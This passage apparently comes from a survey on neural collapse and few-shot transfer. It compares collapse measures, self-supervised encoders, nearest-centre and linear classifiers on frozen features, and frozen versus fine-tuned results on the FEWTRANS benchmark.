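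This is the strongest evidence that collapse on source classes can itself harm transfer, but it does not settle the few-shot case, because Harun and colleagues trained a new classifier on each new dataset's labelled data rather than on one or five images per class. Variance perpendicular to the lines between class centres does the most harm when there are few shots, so the best amount of collapse may be higher for few-shot tasks. None of these experiments varied both collapse and the number of shots.

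### Collapse on the new classes

Results are more consistent when researchers measure collapse on the new classes. Li and colleagues froze a range of networks pretrained on ImageNet, fitted linear classifiers to four other datasets, and found that networks with more collapsed features on the new training data were more accurate on the new test data. The same held across the layers of a single network. Their measure is $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger})/k$, where $\Sigma_W$ is the average covariance within classes, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class centres, and the dagger marks the pseudo-inverse. Unlike the CDNV, it ignores variance in directions along which the class centres do not differ.

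Their result for layers can be reconciled with that of Harun and colleagues, who found that more collapsed layers transfer worse, if Harun and colleagues measured collapse on the source classes, as their setup suggests. A late layer can pack all photographs of dogs so tightly together that it lowers the source CDNV but fails to separate breeds.

Li and colleagues also compared three networks on few-shot tasks, and the two with more collapse on the new classes were more accurate. On mini-ImageNet, a four-layer network reached 52.0% accuracy with one shot and 69.1% with five, while the better of the two 12-layer residual networks reached 60.2% and 77.2%. Three networks are too few to separate the effect of collapse from that of a larger architecture.

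Even on the new classes, more collapse on the training images does not always mean higher test accuracy. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a whole ResNet-50 on a dataset of cat and dog breeds, their measure on the training images, which is lower when features are more collapsed, fell from 1.49 to 0.12, but test accuracy also fell, from 90.9% to 86.3%. On aircraft models, fine-tuning reduced the measure from 19.8 to 0.25 and raised accuracy from 44.8% to 83.5%. Fine-tuning can change the features so that the training images collapse but the test images do not. This cannot happen with a frozen feature map, because the map does not depend on the new labels.

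Collapse on the new classes is thus a good predictor of transfer accuracy for frozen features, but estimating it takes many labels from those classes. It therefore cannot replace the source CDNV, which in the theory should predict accuracy before anyone has seen the new classes.

### Self-supervised encoders

Self-supervised training is a different test because it uses no source labels that could cause the features to collapse. Luthra and colleagues found that the directional CDNV of their mini-ImageNet networks still fell sharply during training, while the ordinary CDNV fell only modestly and sometimes rose. They also found that the variance along the line joining two class means dropped quickly, while much of the variance at right angles to it remained throughout.

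Good few-shot features therefore do not require neural collapse in the original sense. The results also suggest why source collapse is an unreliable predictor of accuracy on new classes. Supervised training removes variance that is not needed to predict the source labels, but some of this variance may distinguish new classes. A network that reduces variance only in particular directions can keep the rest available for other distinctions.

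Luthra and colleagues tested whether one network can support several distinctions at once. They trained a ResNet-18 without labels on synthetic images of 64 by 64 pixels that vary independently in colour, background, shape and size. They then compared the directions of the lines that join class centres for different properties, such as the line between red and blue images and the one between squares and circles. Many of these lines pointed in similar directions in an untrained network, but they quickly became almost perpendicular during training. They also cite a 2023 study by Ben-Shaul and colleagues, in which self-supervised networks became better at nearest-centre classification for several sets of labels at the same time.

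These networks were pretrained on unlabelled images of the same classes, so the measurements do not show how low the directional CDNV is on classes missing from pretraining.

### Nearest centres on current encoders

Since Galanti and colleagues ran their experiments, practitioners have largely replaced networks trained on 64 classes with encoders trained on millions of images or texts. *Knowledge Fermentation* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026) tested eight frozen encoders on ten image and four text datasets. Each task used all the classes in its dataset, from 8 to 200, so it was much harder than the usual five-class task. The table gives the average accuracy over 62 combinations of dataset and encoder.

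| Classifier on frozen features | 1 shot | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest centre | 52.4% | 62.2% | 69.6% | 74.3% | 77.5% |
| Logistic regression | 52.7% | 63.5% | 71.7% | 77.5% | 81.8% |
| Their method, labelled examples only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 72.7% | 78.6% | 82.8% |
| Soft k-means, with unlabelled test inputs | 61.1% | 67.7% | 72.4% | 75.1% | 76.9% |
| Their method, with unlabelled test inputs | 65.8% | 75.0% | 79.5% | 82.5% | 84.5% |

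With one or two shots, the nearest-centre rule, which the theory uses, is within about a point of logistic regression in accuracy, but by 16 shots it trails by 4.3 points.

The other rows fit the analysis of shots. Soft k-means still classifies by nearest centre but uses the unlabelled test inputs to improve the estimated centres. This adds 8.7 points at one shot and nothing at 16, as one would expect if poorly estimated centres cause many of the mistakes at one shot and few at 16.

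Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues instead change how the classifier measures distance. They pool the deviations from the class centres across all classes of a task, find the directions in which these deviations vary most, and shrink the features along them. In terms of the shot bounds, this raises the effective dimension of the classes, so random deviations of test points and centres cancel better. The method helped most with CLIP, where it beat logistic regression by 2.1 points. A few shared directions account for most of the variation within classes in CLIP's features. The text encoders' features already varied nearly equally in all directions, and the method changed little.

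### FEWTRANS and the limits of freezing

Few-shot benchmarks can mislead when they use only a few tasks. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one encoder's accuracy on satellite images ranged from below 50% to above 80%, depending on the one-shot task. Their benchmark, FEWTRANS, therefore draws 600 tasks from each of ten datasets. Most tasks have between 2 and 15 classes. Each class has up to ten labelled images, and the number varies between classes.

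Their comparison of pretrained networks fine-tunes all weights, so it is only indirect evidence about frozen features. Six of the networks were pretrained on the standard ImageNet collection with 1,000 classes. Of these, a ResNet-50 averaged 68.9%, and the other five, two trained with labels and three without, all averaged between 77.4% and 78.0%. If strong source collapse greatly helped or hurt accuracy, the networks trained with labels would probably differ more from those trained without, unless fine-tuning removes the difference.

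The pretraining data made more difference. DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder trained on 142 million images, reached 85.3% in its base version. A supervised network trained on 14 million ImageNet images from a much larger set of classes averaged 79.5%, only 1.5 points above the best of the six. It was about five to six points ahead of all six on flowers, fungi and plant diseases, but had no advantage on most of the other datasets. The larger ImageNet collection has many more plant categories, so this pattern is consistent with source classes helping mainly with new classes that resemble them. The network was also trained on more images and had a different architecture, which may account for part of the difference.

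Luo and colleagues compared frozen and fine-tuned features from CLIP's image encoder. A linear classifier on the frozen features averaged 77.2% accuracy, full fine-tuning 81.0%, and the best specialised method 82.3%. The accuracy lost by freezing the encoder varied widely between datasets.

| Dataset | Frozen, linear classifier | All weights fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 95.5% | 95.9% |
| Human actions | 91.6% | 93.0% |
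| Fungi | 56.8% | 58.9% |
| Satellite images | 81.5% | 87.6% |
| Simple drawings | 70.8% | 78.9% |
| Plant diseases | 75.3% | 83.7% |

Freezing the feature map instead of fine-tuning it lowered accuracy by about a point or less on flowers and on sketches of ImageNet objects, but by eight points on simple drawings and plant diseases. Fine-tuning helped little on fungi, the hardest dataset, so low accuracy alone does not explain the difference. For some kinds of image, ten or fewer examples per class are evidently enough to improve the features, and a classifier on a frozen feature map cannot make that improvement.
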